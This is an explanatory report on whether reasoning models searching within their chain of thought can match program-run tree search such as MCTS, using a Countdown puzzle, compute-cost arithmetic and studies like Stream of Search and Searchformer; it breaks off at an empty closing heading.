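# Whether in-context search in reasoning models can match structured tree search, and what the efficiency gaps imply

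## What are tree search and in-context search?

Tree search and in-context search are two ways of using a large language model to solve a problem that it would not reliably solve on the first try. In both, the model generates possible steps towards a solution, and when some turn out to be wrong, the search resumes from an earlier point. In structured tree search, a program outside the model stores the partial solutions and decides which one to extend next. With in-context search, the model does this itself by writing its attempts, its judgements of them and its fresh starts into one continuous text, so earlier attempts remain in its context.

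Both methods use inference compute, which is computation spent answering a question rather than training the model. Spending more of it is usually called test-time scaling. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that the term covers several algorithms, and that results are hard to compare when researchers treat the algorithms as interchangeable.

### The basic terms

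A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, appends it, and repeats. A chain of thought is the text a model writes between the question and the answer. Each extra token gives the model more computation to use on the answer. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a fraction, full of powers of x, that simplifies to 1. Leading models of 2024 never got it right when they had to answer immediately, though the simplification takes only a few lines of school algebra when written out.

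A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers usually train these models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, such as reaching the correct answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples of reasoning models.

To talk about search, it helps to cut a chain of thought into steps. Xiang and colleagues define a *state* as the question plus all the steps written so far, in other words a partial solution. Taking a step adds it to the end and produces a new state. A finished solution earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Three more terms follow from this:

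- The *policy* is whatever proposes the next step from a given state. Here it is the language model, which gives each possible step some probability.
- A *verifier* judges finished answers. It may be a program, such as a test suite for computer code, or a trained model. A trained model is only a stand-in for correctness, and can be wrong.
- A *value function* judges unfinished work. It takes a partial solution and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance that this start will lead to a correct answer.

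### One puzzle, solved three ways

In one arithmetic puzzle, the goal is to make 308 from the numbers 1, 4, 8 and 11, using each number once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One solution is 8 − 1 = 7, then 4 × 7 = 28, then 11 × 28 = 308.

The puzzle belongs to a family called Countdown. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses Countdown for its experiments because it has a high branching factor (the number of possible next steps from a partial solution). Four numbers make six pairs, and each pair can be combined with any of four operations, so there are 24 possible first steps. Each of them leaves three numbers and 12 possible second steps, and then two numbers and 4 possible last steps. That makes 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 complete sequences. Only four of them end at 308, and all four multiply 4, 7 and 11 together in some order. A player who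 picked every step at random would succeed about once in 288 attempts.

The same counting shows how a value function can guide search. After 8 − 1 = 7, the random player has 48 ways to finish, of which 3 work, so the value of that state is 1/16. After 4 × 11 = 44, the value is 1/48. After any of the other 22 first steps, the value is zero, so searching further from there is useless. A computer can count every way to finish a puzzle this small, but not a hard mathematics problem, so there the value function has to be an estimate.

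**Independent attempts.** In the simplest approach, the model answers the puzzle many times from scratch, without searching among partial solutions, and a verifier picks out a correct answer if there is one. One attempt might go 8 × 11 = 88, 4 × 88 = 352, 352 − 1 = 351. Another might start with 4 × 8 = 32 and end somewhere else. A third might start with 8 − 1 = 7 and reach 308. This is called parallel sampling, or best-of-N, and researchers often measure it by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If there is no verifier, a vote among the answers can replace it. Xiang and colleagues note two drawbacks: the model finishes each attempt even if the first step ruined it, and it may generate the same correct opening repeatedly.

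**A tree held by a program.** Here the program starts with one stored state, the four numbers, and calls the model for a few possible next steps. Suppose it gets back three:

- 8 × 11 = 88, leaving 1, 4 and 88
- 8 − 1 = 7, leaving 4, 7 and 11
- 4 × 8 = 32, leaving 1, 11 and 32

The program stores all three as branches and scores them with a value function. The target is large, so the branch with 88 might score best. The program calls the model on that branch and gets 4 × 88 = 352, leaving 352 and 1. No operation on those two numbers gives 308, so the program drops the branch and returns to the state with 4, 7 and 11. That state is still in storage, so the model does not have to produce 8 − 1 = 7 again. From there, 4 × 7 = 28 and 11 × 28 = 308, which is the target.

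According to Xiang and colleagues, a program can carry out any tree search if it can stop an attempt before it reaches an answer and return to any earlier state that looks promising. No single early choice then binds the whole attempt. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as controlling commitment at the level of intermediate states, and finds it most useful where an early decision can make later recovery impossible. The drawback is that the model doesn't see what happened on other branches. When the program calls the model on the branch with 4, 7 and 11, it normally supplies only the question and that branch's steps, so the model has no record of the failure at 352, which happened on a different branch.

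**One stream of text.** A reasoning model that searches in context might write something like this:

> I'll start with the big numbers. 8 × 11 = 88, and 4 × 88 = 352. That's too large, and the 1 can't fix it. It's over by 352 − 308 = 44, which is 4 × 11, so I need 7 lots of 4 × 11 instead of 8. Going back to the start, 8 − 1 = 7, 4 × 7 = 28, and 11 × 28 = 308.

The stream leaves a branch and returns to the starting position, as the program did. But it returns only in what the text means, because the failed attempt stays in the stream and the model can still use it. In this example the model does use it, since the size of the error indicates the missing step. The report calls this kind of judgement, written into the stream, "reflection".

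The record takes up room, however, and a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. Gandhi and colleagues kept to puzzles with four numbers because the written-out search for five could run to 60,000 tokens, and their model's context window was 4,096.

They ran conventional search programs on Countdown puzzles and wrote out each search, dead ends included, as a single sequence of text. A language model can train on this linearised search trace as on any other text. They spelled out the current state, the goal, each return to an earlier state and each check against the target. They left out the value estimates and the reasons for dropping a branch, so that the model would have to form its own. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) does the reverse, rebuilding search trees from what models write while playing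 a game. It is less clear whether the long chains of thought of commercial models amount to search in this sense, and researchers have disputed it since o1 appeared.

Hariri and colleagues draw the same three-way distinction more generally. A method can use its compute on a single trajectory, on a collection of finished answers, or on competing unfinished answers. They add that many practical systems are hybrids. For example, a program might run a tree search several times and then take a vote.

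### How a program chooses the next branch

Tree search is much older than language models. The standard methods differ mainly in the order they visit states. Breadth-first search tries every possible first step before it looks at any second step. Depth-first search follows one path until it succeeds, and if it gets stuck, it backs up to the last point where it still has an untried step. Best-first search keeps a list of the states it has reached but not yet extended, and always extends the one with the highest estimated value.

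All three appear in work on language models. Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, uses the model both to propose steps and to score them. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (2026) describes it as running breadth-first or depth-first search over the resulting tree of partial solutions.

If the value function gives a bad branch a high score, best-first search will keep working there and may never look at the branch it should have taken. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) deals with this by keeping statistics on each branch and revising them as results come in. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces MCTS to Rémi Coulom's 2006 work on computer Go. The version for language models has no opponent and looks for a good sequence of steps. It runs in rounds of four phases each.

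*Selection.* The program starts at the top of the tree and moves down, at each state taking the step *a* with the highest score, until it arrives at a state that it has not yet extended. The usual formula with language models is:

score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average value found so far on the branch that begins with step *a*, and *P*(*a*) is the policy's probability for that step. *N* is the number of times the search has visited the current state, *n*(*a*) is the number of times it has gone down this branch, and *c* is a constant that sets the weight of exploration. The first term is larger for branches that have done well. The second is larger for branches that the model considers likely and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks each time the search goes down the branch.

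Suppose the search has visited the start of the 308 puzzle nine times, *c* is 1, and every estimate so far is zero. The model gives 8 × 11 a probability of 0.6, and the search has tried it six times. The model gives 8 − 1 and 4 × 8 a probability of 0.2 each, and the search has tried 8 − 1 once and 4 × 8 twice. The scores are 0.26 for 8 × 11, 0.30 for 8 − 1 and 0.20 for 4 × 8, so the program picks 8 − 1 next, even though the model rates 8 × 11 as three times as likely.

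*Expansion.* The program calls the model for new steps from the state it has reached, which has 4, 7 and 11 left, and adds them to the tree. One new step is 4 × 7 = 28, which leaves 11 and 28.

*Evaluation.* The program estimates how good the new state is. It can use a trained value function, or it can have the model complete the solution from that point many times and count the successes, which is why this phase is often called simulation. Xiang and colleagues counted successes over 128 completions for each partial solution. This requires knowing the right answer in advance, so the technique is better suited to making training data than to answering new questions. Suppose the estimate for 11 and 28 is 0.4.

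*Back-propagation.* The program passes this number back up the path it took, updating the average and visit count at each step. The branch that begins with 8 − 1 now has two visits and an average of 0.2. In the next round its score is 0.41, against 0.27 for 8 × 11, so the search follows the 8 − 1 branch again. The rounds continue until a verifier accepts an answer or the budget runs out.

Wei and colleagues consider MCTS the more robust choice on long problems where early signs are scarce or misleading, because it learns from results and does not depend on a single score for each state. But it still needs a usable estimate, and the same survey reports that a poor one can make additional search harmful. In-context search needs no formula or visit counts, but any guidance about where to search has to come from the model's training.

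### What it would mean to match tree search

In January 2025, Xiang and colleagues gave two possible reasons to move search from an outside program into the model. The first is efficiency. A model with all its earlier attempts in context can avoid repeating them, and repetition is common in natural language, where two branches often express the same idea in different words. The second is that if reinforcement learning acts on how a model searches, and not just on its answers, training might discover new methods of reasoning, which might solve kinds of problems that tree search could not. They judged that the public evidence at the time made a clear case for efficiency but a weak one for solving new kinds of problems.

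The question is harder than it looks because "match" can mean at least three things. For each method, we can plot the share of problems solved against the compute budget. Hariri and colleagues define such a curve for any method of this sort and note that it does not have to rise all the way.

Two methods match in **reach** if they would solve the same problems given unlimited compute. This is a very weak requirement. All three ways of solving the 308 puzzle meet it, and so does the random player, who will eventually find the answer. For the same reason, Xiang and colleagues argue that tree search has no fundamental advantage over parallel sampling in theory, only a practical one. If the model gives a correct solution any nonzero probability, enough attempts will produce it, and a reliable verifier will recognise it. In-context search runs in a single stream that ends when the context window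 is full, so "unlimited compute" has to include some way of continuing after that.

**The same accuracy at the same budget** means that the two curves have the same height at a particular budget, say 10,000 tokens per problem. Most head-to-head experiments test this. The result holds for that budget and depends on counting all compute, including what the verifier and the value function use.

**The same rate of improvement** means that the two curves climb equally steeply as the budget grows. For example, one method might solve 30% of problems with 1,000 tokens, 40% with 10,000 and 50% with 100,000, while another solves 20%, 40% and 60% with the same budgets. An experiment run only at 10,000 tokens would show them to be equal, although the second gains twice as much from every tenfold increase. Conversely, if one method always needs four times as many tokens as the other for the same result,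 both gain equally from a doubling of the budget while their curves are climbing steadily, but the first never catches up with the same budget.

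## How does each kind of search spend its compute?

On a long problem, the work done after an unnoticed mistake is usually the largest waste of compute. Both kinds of search reduce this waste by abandoning bad partial solutions early, but they use compute in different ways to do so.

### The price of finding mistakes late

If a problem needs 30 correct steps in a row and a model gets each step right with probability 0.7, an independent attempt succeeds with probability 0.7³⁰, or about once in 44,000 tries. Every attempt runs to its 30th step even if the first was wrong, so finding a correct solution takes about 1.3 million steps on average. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) describe the same decline in general terms, with the success rate over *n* steps falling as *pⁿ* when each step is right with probability *p*.

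If a perfect check follows every step, the model redraws a wrong step straight away and keeps everything before it. Each correct step takes 1/0.7 tries on average, so the 30-step solution takes 30/0.7, or about 43 tries.

Part of this saving comes from stopping early and part from keeping the correct steps. If the check ends an attempt at its first mistake but the model has to start over, the average attempt lasts only 3.3 steps, and reaching a correct solution takes about 148,000 steps in total. Stopping early therefore reduces the number of steps by a factor of nine. Returning to the last correct state instead of starting over reduces it by a further factor of about 3,450.

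Real checks make mistakes. Suppose the check rejects 10% of correct steps and accepts 10% of wrong ones. Rejecting a correct step wastes only that step, but accepting a wrong one ruins the attempt. About 95.5% of the accepted steps are correct, so an attempt gets through all 30 with a probability of about 25%. A correct solution then takes about 184 steps on average, still far fewer than 1.3 million. However, the success rate still falls exponentially with the number of steps, though more slowly. On a problem with 300 steps, only about one attempt in 1.15 million would finish without an error using the same check.

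| Method on the 30-step problem | Average steps per correct solution |
|---|---|
| Complete independent attempts | 1,330,000 |
| Perfect check, restart after a mistake | 148,000 |
| Check that is right 90% of the time, redraw rejected steps | 184 |
| Perfect check, redraw wrong steps | 43 |

The table leaves out the compute used by the checks. It also assumes that the check's errors are random, whereas a trained value function may make the same kind of error repeatedly. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) gives an example in which a value function slightly overrates every partial text that ends in a particular letter. If a program uses this function to choose one letter at a time, the bias adds up, and a long text ends up far from the intended mix of letters. Every text is still acceptable, so the error wouldn't matter to someone who needs only one valid answer.

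Rohatgi and colleagues' second example is more relevant to search. The value function is one step late, so it can't help with the current choice but does show whether the previous one was good. A program that only moves forward doesn't benefit from this information. They therefore let the program erase steps at random, with probabilities that depend on the value estimates, and prove that this stops a broad class of errors from growing with the length of the text.

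*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) tested tree search on mathematics and on writing database queries. Tree search needed a check with at least 90% accuracy to do significantly better than ranking finished answers. The language models used as checks were less accurate than that, and with them tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower for a negligible gain. The 90% threshold applies to those tasks and to models from 2024, but the comparison is useful because ranking finished answers also benefits from a better check.

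On some problems, a program can do without a check. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, sample each step repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer has probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the correct answer wins with probability *pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*). With *p* = 0.7 and a lead of eight votes, the method gets a given step right 99.9% of the time and 30 steps in a row right about 97% of the time, using about 600 samples in total. Their system used this method to solve a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with more than a million moves, without error.

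Voting works only when the correct step is the most popular one. That is a reasonable assumption when the model is executing a known plan, which is the case Meyerson and colleagues studied. In the 308 puzzle, the model gave the useless opening 8 × 11 a probability of 0.6, so a vote would choose it nearly every time.

### What the program contributes to a tree search

The program stores the search tree, so it can return exactly to any earlier state and has a complete record of the search. The model doesn't need the tree in its context, so the context for each call can be short. Meyerson and colleagues argue that this makes each step more reliable, because a model's outputs become less reliable as its context grows.

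Branches with the same opening can also share work. As *SwiftCache* (2026) explains, the model processes each new token using all the tokens before it, through an operation called attention. Attention uses two sets of numbers for every earlier token, called keys and values, which the software stores in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. *SGLang* (2023) points out that a token's entries depend only on the tokens up to that point. Two branches can therefore use the same entries for the text they share at the start.

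If ten branches share a 900-token opening and each adds 100 tokens, the tree search generates 1,900 tokens, while ten independent attempts would generate 10,000. Reusing the opening's stored numbers does not affect accuracy, because they are identical to recomputed ones. According to *CachePrune* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini use this kind of sharing in their commercial services.

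Separate branches can also run at the same time, though the program may have to wait for value estimates before it can choose the next ones. *ArborKV* (2026) identifies the memory used by the KV cache as the bottleneck when a program keeps many branches open at once. The program can delete the cache entries for a branch it has dropped, but if it later returns to that branch, the model has to compute them again.

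### What tree search pays for guidance

Estimating the value of a step can take far more tokens than generating it. Xiang and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to build an MCTS tree for one mathematics problem, with 128 completions for each estimate. Building the tree took up to 20 million tokens and up to half an hour, and cost about $100. (Elsewhere in the paper, they put the cost of a single training example at up to hundreds of dollars.) If a completion has 1,000 tokens, one estimate uses 128,000 tokens, so 20 million tokens are enough for only about 156 estimates.

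Gemini also solved this problem in 8 of 128 independent attempts, so anyone who wanted only the answer and could recognise it would have needed about 16 attempts on average. Xiang and colleagues wanted a record of the search to use as training data, which better justifies spending $100. But their first tree contained a lot of pointless backtracking. The search sometimes moved away from states with an estimated value of 1.0, which they attribute to the exploration term in the MCTS formula.

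A trained value function uses much less compute because it needs only one pass over the partial solution. But a more accurate value function usually takes more compute to run, which leaves less for exploring. Wei and colleagues conclude from their survey that spending roughly 20–30% of inference compute on evaluation gives robust gains.

Tree search can also waste compute by repeating work. A program that compares states as text treats "3+4=7" and "4+3=7" as different, and may explore both. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives this example in a study of tree search on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With best-first search, raising the number of proposed next steps from five to ten improved accuracy by only 0.5%, because many of the extra steps duplicated others.

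They then used a small language model to group new steps by meaning and merged each group into one state. This reduced the average number of tokens MCTS used per problem from 10,700 to 3,030, while accuracy went from 83.8% to 84.5%. Merging can also discard real alternatives, such as when 3 + 4 is merged with 3 + 5. Before further training, the small model often missed such differences between numbers. *Chopping Trees* (2025) also merges equivalent steps before they enter the tree. Much of the repeated computation is therefore avoidable, and comparisons that use tree search without merging understate how efficient it can be.

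Noisy estimates also waste compute by making best-first search keep switching between branches, so it can run out of budget with many promising ones unfinished. Wang and colleagues found that a value function could give very different scores to correct solutions of the same problem, partly because of differences in wording.

### What a single stream saves

The compute a single stream saves by keeping its failures in context depends on how much of the search space each failure rules out. Wolf and colleagues explain that rejecting a complete solution barely narrows the search, whereas rejecting its first wrong step removes every solution that begins with the same steps. In the 308 puzzle, which has 1,152 possible sequences, rejecting one complete sequence removes only that sequence, but rejecting 8 × 11 as a first step removes 48. The researchers' analysis finds no lasting advantage over independent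 attempts if the model notices only late mistakes.

A lesson from one branch can also apply to branches that share no steps with it. Suppose that after a failed attempt the model factorises the target and finds that 308 = 4 × 7 × 11. The puzzle already includes 4 and 11, so the model only has to make 7 from 1 and 8. It has skipped nearly the whole tree without using value estimates.

A tree search can also pass lessons between branches, but it passes on only what its designer chose, whereas a single stream retains everything by default. In *Agent Alpha* (2026), a tree search for AI systems that operate a computer, the model writes a reflection at the end of each path it explores, and the program supplies these reflections on later passes through the tree.

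A model that searches in context can also vary the size of its steps, dropping one idea after a few words and following another for several pages. A tree search program needs a rule for where one step ends and the next begins. According to Wei and colleagues, small steps allow more flexible guidance but create more branches, which take more compute, while large steps make the tree smaller but the feedback less precise.

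One online chess game shows how far this kind of reasoning can shrink a tree. Black was behind and short of time, with two pieces aimed at a pawn in front of the white king. White could soon block the attack with a bishop, so Black had to open the line immediately by moving a rook. Most rook moves allowed White to give check with the queen and then block with the bishop. Only three prevented this, and one of those let White escape by trading the queen for a rook and a bishop. Black chose one of the other two, gave up the rook, and checkmated White a few moves later.

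The player reported doing very little tree search and mostly looking for conditions that the next move had to meet. Each condition ruled out many moves before the player had calculated any of them. A chess program with good rules of thumb also ignores most of the tree, but the player argued that a program's rules are more general, while people find conditions specific to the position. A player's recollection is weak evidence of how the moves came about, but the example illustrates how a constraint can replace search.

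*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* reports that models with larger search trees in their written reasoning tended to win more games. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, produced larger trees and won more often at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. The weights were the same at both settings, so the extra computation must have helped. But the high setting also gives the model more tokens for everything else it does, so the larger trees may not explain the extra wins.

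### What a single stream pays

In-context search has no stored state to load, so to return to an earlier point, the model has to restate it or refer back to it. Copying a 900-token partial solution ten times takes 9,000 tokens. A short reference takes fewer, but then the model has to find the right passage among many failed attempts. Xiang and colleagues found that o1 went over the same derivations several times in its written reasoning, so having earlier attempts in context does not reliably prevent repetition. Wolf and colleagues add that a model may return to a partial solution it has already rejected and get stuck in a loop.

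A stream is also slow, because the model must generate each token before it can start the next. At 50 tokens per second, a hundred branches of 1,000 tokens take 20 seconds if they run at once, but 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, in a single stream.

Attention uses more compute as the stream gets longer. The amount depends on the number of token pairs, which is about *n*²/2 for a text of *n* tokens. A hundred separate contexts of 1,000 tokens each have about 50 million pairs in total, while one stream of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion, or 100 times as many.

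Total compute rises by much less than this, because attention is only part of the work. The model also runs every token through its weights, which takes the same amount of compute however long the context is. In a model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers and a width of 8,192 (the number of values that represent each token inside the model), running a token through the weights takes about 140 billion operations, and comparing one pair of tokens takes about 2.6 million. In a separate context, the model compares each token with an average of 500 earlier ones, which adds about 1.3 billion operations. In the long stream, the average is 50,000, which adds about 131 billion. The totals are about 141 billion and 271 billion operations per token, so the single stream uses about 1.9 times as much compute.

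The ratio gets worse with length. With 1,000 branches in a million-token stream, the same model would use about ten times as much compute as with separate contexts.

*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) describes a way to limit this growth. The model reasons in chunks of fixed size, for example 8,000 tokens, and carries only a short piece of text from each chunk into the next. The compute for attention then grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning. But the model can no longer attend to failures left out of the carried text, so it loses some of the main benefit of a single stream.

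### Why the choice of unit matters

Wei and colleagues recommend that researchers report four quantities: the compute used to generate steps, the compute used to evaluate them, the cost of verifying answers, and the elapsed time. They approximate the total compute as

total ≈ 2 × *P* × *T* + 2 × *P*ₑ × *T*ₑ + *V*

*P* is the number of weights in the model that generates the steps, and *T* is the number of tokens it processes. *P*ₑ and *T*ₑ are the same quantities for the model that evaluates the steps, and *V* is the compute used for verification. The factor of 2 counts one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. The formula leaves out attention, which adds little compute for short contexts but a lot for long streams.

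To see how much the unit matters, suppose three methods solve the same problem with the 70-billion-weight model. The single stream uses 100,000 tokens. The tree search explores 60 branches of 1,000 tokens, ten at a time, and an evaluator of the same size reads each branch once. Parallel sampling makes 150 attempts of 1,000 tokens, all at once, and a test program checks the answers using negligible compute. Generated tokens cost $5 per million, and tokens the evaluator reads cost $1 per million.

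| | Single stream | Tree search | Parallel sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 100,000 | 60,000 | 150,000 |
| Operations by the formula (× 10¹⁵) | 14 | 17 | 21 |
| Operations including attention (× 10¹⁵) | 27 | 17 | 21 |
| Price | $0.50 | $0.36 | $0.75 |
| Elapsed time | 33 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 seconds |

The numbers are invented, but they show that any of the three methods can rank first, depending on the measure. Tree search generates the fewest tokens and has the lowest price. The single stream uses the least compute by the formula, but the most once attention is included. Parallel sampling is by far the fastest, although it generates the most tokens.

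Even for a single method, one measure of compute can improve without another. *DeFT* (2024) changes how the hardware reads the KV cache during tree search, so that it doesn't reload a shared opening for every branch. This removes 73–99% of the cache traffic and makes generation up to 2.23 times as fast, but it doesn't reduce the number of tokens.

Published comparisons often count only generated tokens. Wang and colleagues do this, for example, even though their value function on GSM8K was as large as the model that generated the steps. If the value function processed each generated token once, the actual compute under the formula would be about twice what their token counts suggest.

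## Do reasoning models search inside their chain of thought?

The comparison so far has assumed that a reasoning model searches while it writes. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, nobody outside the company could be sure of this, because OpenAI hid most of the model's chain of thought and said little about the training. Since then, researchers have trained small models to search in text and have checked whether the traces of commercial-scale models contain anything like a search.

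### The dispute over o1

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a graph in which the model's accuracy rose with the compute it used to answer. Many observers inferred that a hidden program was running a tree search. That would easily explain the graph, since such a program can use more compute by exploring more branches. OpenAI was also known to have a team working on search.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, at first held a mild version of this view. He suggested that o1 searched one step ahead, with a verifier scoring each candidate step. In December 2024 he took the opposite view in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. There he argued that o1 writes one long chain of thought, and that all the searching happens in training, where reinforcement learning tries out many ways of reasoning.

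Lambert pointed out that OpenAI could have made the graph without a search program, by sampling many answers to each question, sorting them by length and calculating the accuracy of each group. The graph would rise if longer answers were right more often. It would then be weaker evidence than it looked, because it wouldn't show that making the model think for longer improves its accuracy.

He also had some evidence from his own work. His team had trained a model called Tülu 3 with rewards only for correct final answers. When they trained it for longer than was useful, it began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain of thought, even though the training didn't reward checking and involved no tree search.

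Other commentators called what o1 does *implicit search*. They agreed with Lambert that the model runs no search algorithm, but added that the text itself works as a search, because reinforcement learning has taught the model to try alternatives and back out of mistakes as it writes. This second claim is harder to check.

Although the model uses no tree when it answers, it could still have learned from search. A reader of Lambert's post suggested that developers could run a search during training, turn the results into a single chain of thought that starts with a bad answer and switches to a better one, and train the model on that.

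In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of its training, which established that R1 doesn't use a hidden tree search. R1 learned by reinforcement learning with rewards based mainly on final answers, and it answers in one stream. DeepSeek also reported that it had tried MCTS and run into difficulties when scaling it up. OpenAI has disclosed less about o1, though it always described o1 as a model and not as a system of several parts. R1 shows that a reasoning model of this kind doesn't need a hidden tree, although o1 may still have used one.

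### Teaching a model to search

*Stream of Search* came out five months before o1 and trained a model on written-out searches. Gandhi and colleagues first wrote 12 search programs for Countdown puzzles. Ten were versions of breadth-first search that kept one to five branches at each state, and two were versions of depth-first search.

Each program scored states with one of two rough rules. The first adds up the remaining numbers and measures how far the total is from the target. The second measures how far the total is from the nearest factor of the target. In the 308 puzzle, the first rule scores the useless opening 8 × 11 = 88 above the correct one, 8 − 1 = 7, because 1 + 4 + 88 = 93 is closer to 308 than 4 + 7 + 11 = 22 is. The second rule gives the correct opening a perfect score, since 22 is a factor of 308, but it gives the same score to the dead end 4 × 8 = 32, since 1 + 11 + 32 =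 44 is also a factor. With such poor guidance, the programs solved only 57% of the 500,000 puzzles.

The next step was to write each search out as text. In one example the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44, and the target is 18. The program lists five first steps and gives each resulting state a numbered label, so that the text can return to that state later by naming it. It then moves to each state in turn and lists five continuations. It has written out 30 states by the time it takes the last step of a solution: 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12, 30 − 12 = 18.

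Gandhi and colleagues then trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch to predict these traces token by token, including the 43% that never reached a solution. For comparison, they trained an identical model on 500,000 solutions with no mistakes. On puzzles with new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27%, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on solutions.

However, the two models used different amounts of compute per puzzle. The one trained on solutions writes a single path of three steps, while the other can fill its context window with attempts. A puzzle counted as solved if a correct path appeared in the trace. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to use a long trace, but not that searching in text is better than sampling many short answers with the same number of tokens.

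The trained model was slightly less accurate than the average of the programs it had learned from. But its job was harder, because it had to do the arithmetic and keep track of each state itself, while the programs did both exactly. It made about two arithmetic errors per trace. The model also didn't simply copy one program: when Gandhi and colleagues compared the states it visited with those each program visited, the closest match, a depth-first search, had an overlap score of only 0.57 out of 1.

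Finally, the researchers refined the model by rewarding success in two ways. In the first, the model generated new traces, the researchers trained it on 100,000 correct ones, and they repeated the cycle. Three rounds raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The second was a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short traces and used a copy of the model as the value function. It raised accuracy by about 6 points. Both refined models made fewer errors and visited fewer states before finding a solution. They also visited more of the states that the factor rule favours, and solved some puzzles that none of the 12 programs had solved.

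A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), points out a drawback of this approach. To fit the training traces into the model's context window, Gandhi and colleagues had to generate them with programs that cut the search short, and those programs solve fewer puzzles.

Two months before *Stream of Search*, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta (2024) used a similar method in _Beyond A*_ to shorten the search itself. They worked on mazes and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Their traces came from A*, a best-first search that always extends the state with the lowest sum of the path length so far and the estimated distance to the goal. Each trace records every state that A* adds to its list of states to explore or finishes exploring, along with both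 numbers, and ends with the shortest solution.

For more than 90% of new mazes, a model trained on these traces wrote out thousands of tokens without deviating from the real A* search. Lehnert and colleagues then had the smallest Sokoban model, with 45 million weights, write 32 traces for each training puzzle. They replaced the original trace in the training data with the shortest of the 32 if it was shorter than the original and still ended in an optimal solution. After three rounds, the resulting model, Searchformer, solved 93.7% of 200 test puzzles optimally. On those it solved optimally, its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*.

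So a model can start by copying a search algorithm and end up searching in fewer steps than the algorithm did. However, the comparison is with A* using a simple estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and a better estimate would also shorten the search. The model saves steps but not compute, because it performs tens of millions of operations per token, while A* needs only a handful per state. A larger model could also get most of the benefit of search on these puzzles without writing out a search. One with 757 million weights that wrote only solutions solved 92.2% of them optimally.

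### How hard is search to learn?

These successes came from small puzzles with plenty of suitable training data. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens as the problems grow. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, on graphs, which are sets of points joined by one-way links. Given a graph, a start and a goal, the model had to name the next point on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by *lookahead*, roughly how many links a model must follow before it can tell the right direction from a dead end.

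The choice of training graphs made a large difference. Randomly generated graphs almost always have a lookahead of one or two, and a model trained on them did badly on harder cases. A six-layer model trained on graphs spread evenly over all lookaheads was nearly perfect. Another model, trained only on lookaheads up to 12, could handle 13 and 14 but nothing larger.

Saparov and colleagues also worked out how the successful model did it by changing parts of its internal computation one at a time and recording which changes affected the answer. For each point in the graph, the model keeps a set of the points reachable from it. Each layer merges overlapping sets, so the distance covered can double from one layer to the next. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) reaches a similar result in theory, with each layer beyond a threshold doubling how far the model can look ahead before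 a move.

This kind of search leaves no written record because it takes place within the computation of a single token. It covers all the points in the graph at once instead of following one branch at a time. A reasoning model might combine a short search of this kind within each token's computation with a longer search in the text.

As the graphs grew, training failed more often, and with the number of layers fixed at eight, the chance that a model learned the task fell to almost zero. Larger models didn't learn it more reliably.

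Writing out the search steps did not solve the problem either. In one experiment, the model was given a partial depth-first search and had to name the next node to visit, which sometimes required backtracking. Three layers were enough to learn this task for every graph size tested, but training still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples, but each example took so much more compute to process that they used more compute overall.

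Saparov and colleagues said that much larger models might behave differently, and that a curriculum, meaning training that moves gradually from easy problems to hard ones, might help. A later paper, *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), supports the second suggestion. Without any chain of thought, Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, reached a lookahead of 256 when the curriculum raised the lookahead by 8 at a time, but got stuck at 128 when the increments were 64.

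*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a curriculum to teach a very simple transformer to explore trees. In this theoretical study, a model trained only on one-level trees doesn't reliably move back up after it has tried everything below a point in the middle of a tree. Adding two-level trees teaches it to do so. The 2024 failures therefore seem to come at least partly from the training procedure, and are weak evidence that transformers can't search large problems. But these studies train models on search problems that researchers designed for the purpose, while a commercial model has to learn search from mathematics, code and ordinary text.

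### What the traces of real reasoning models contain

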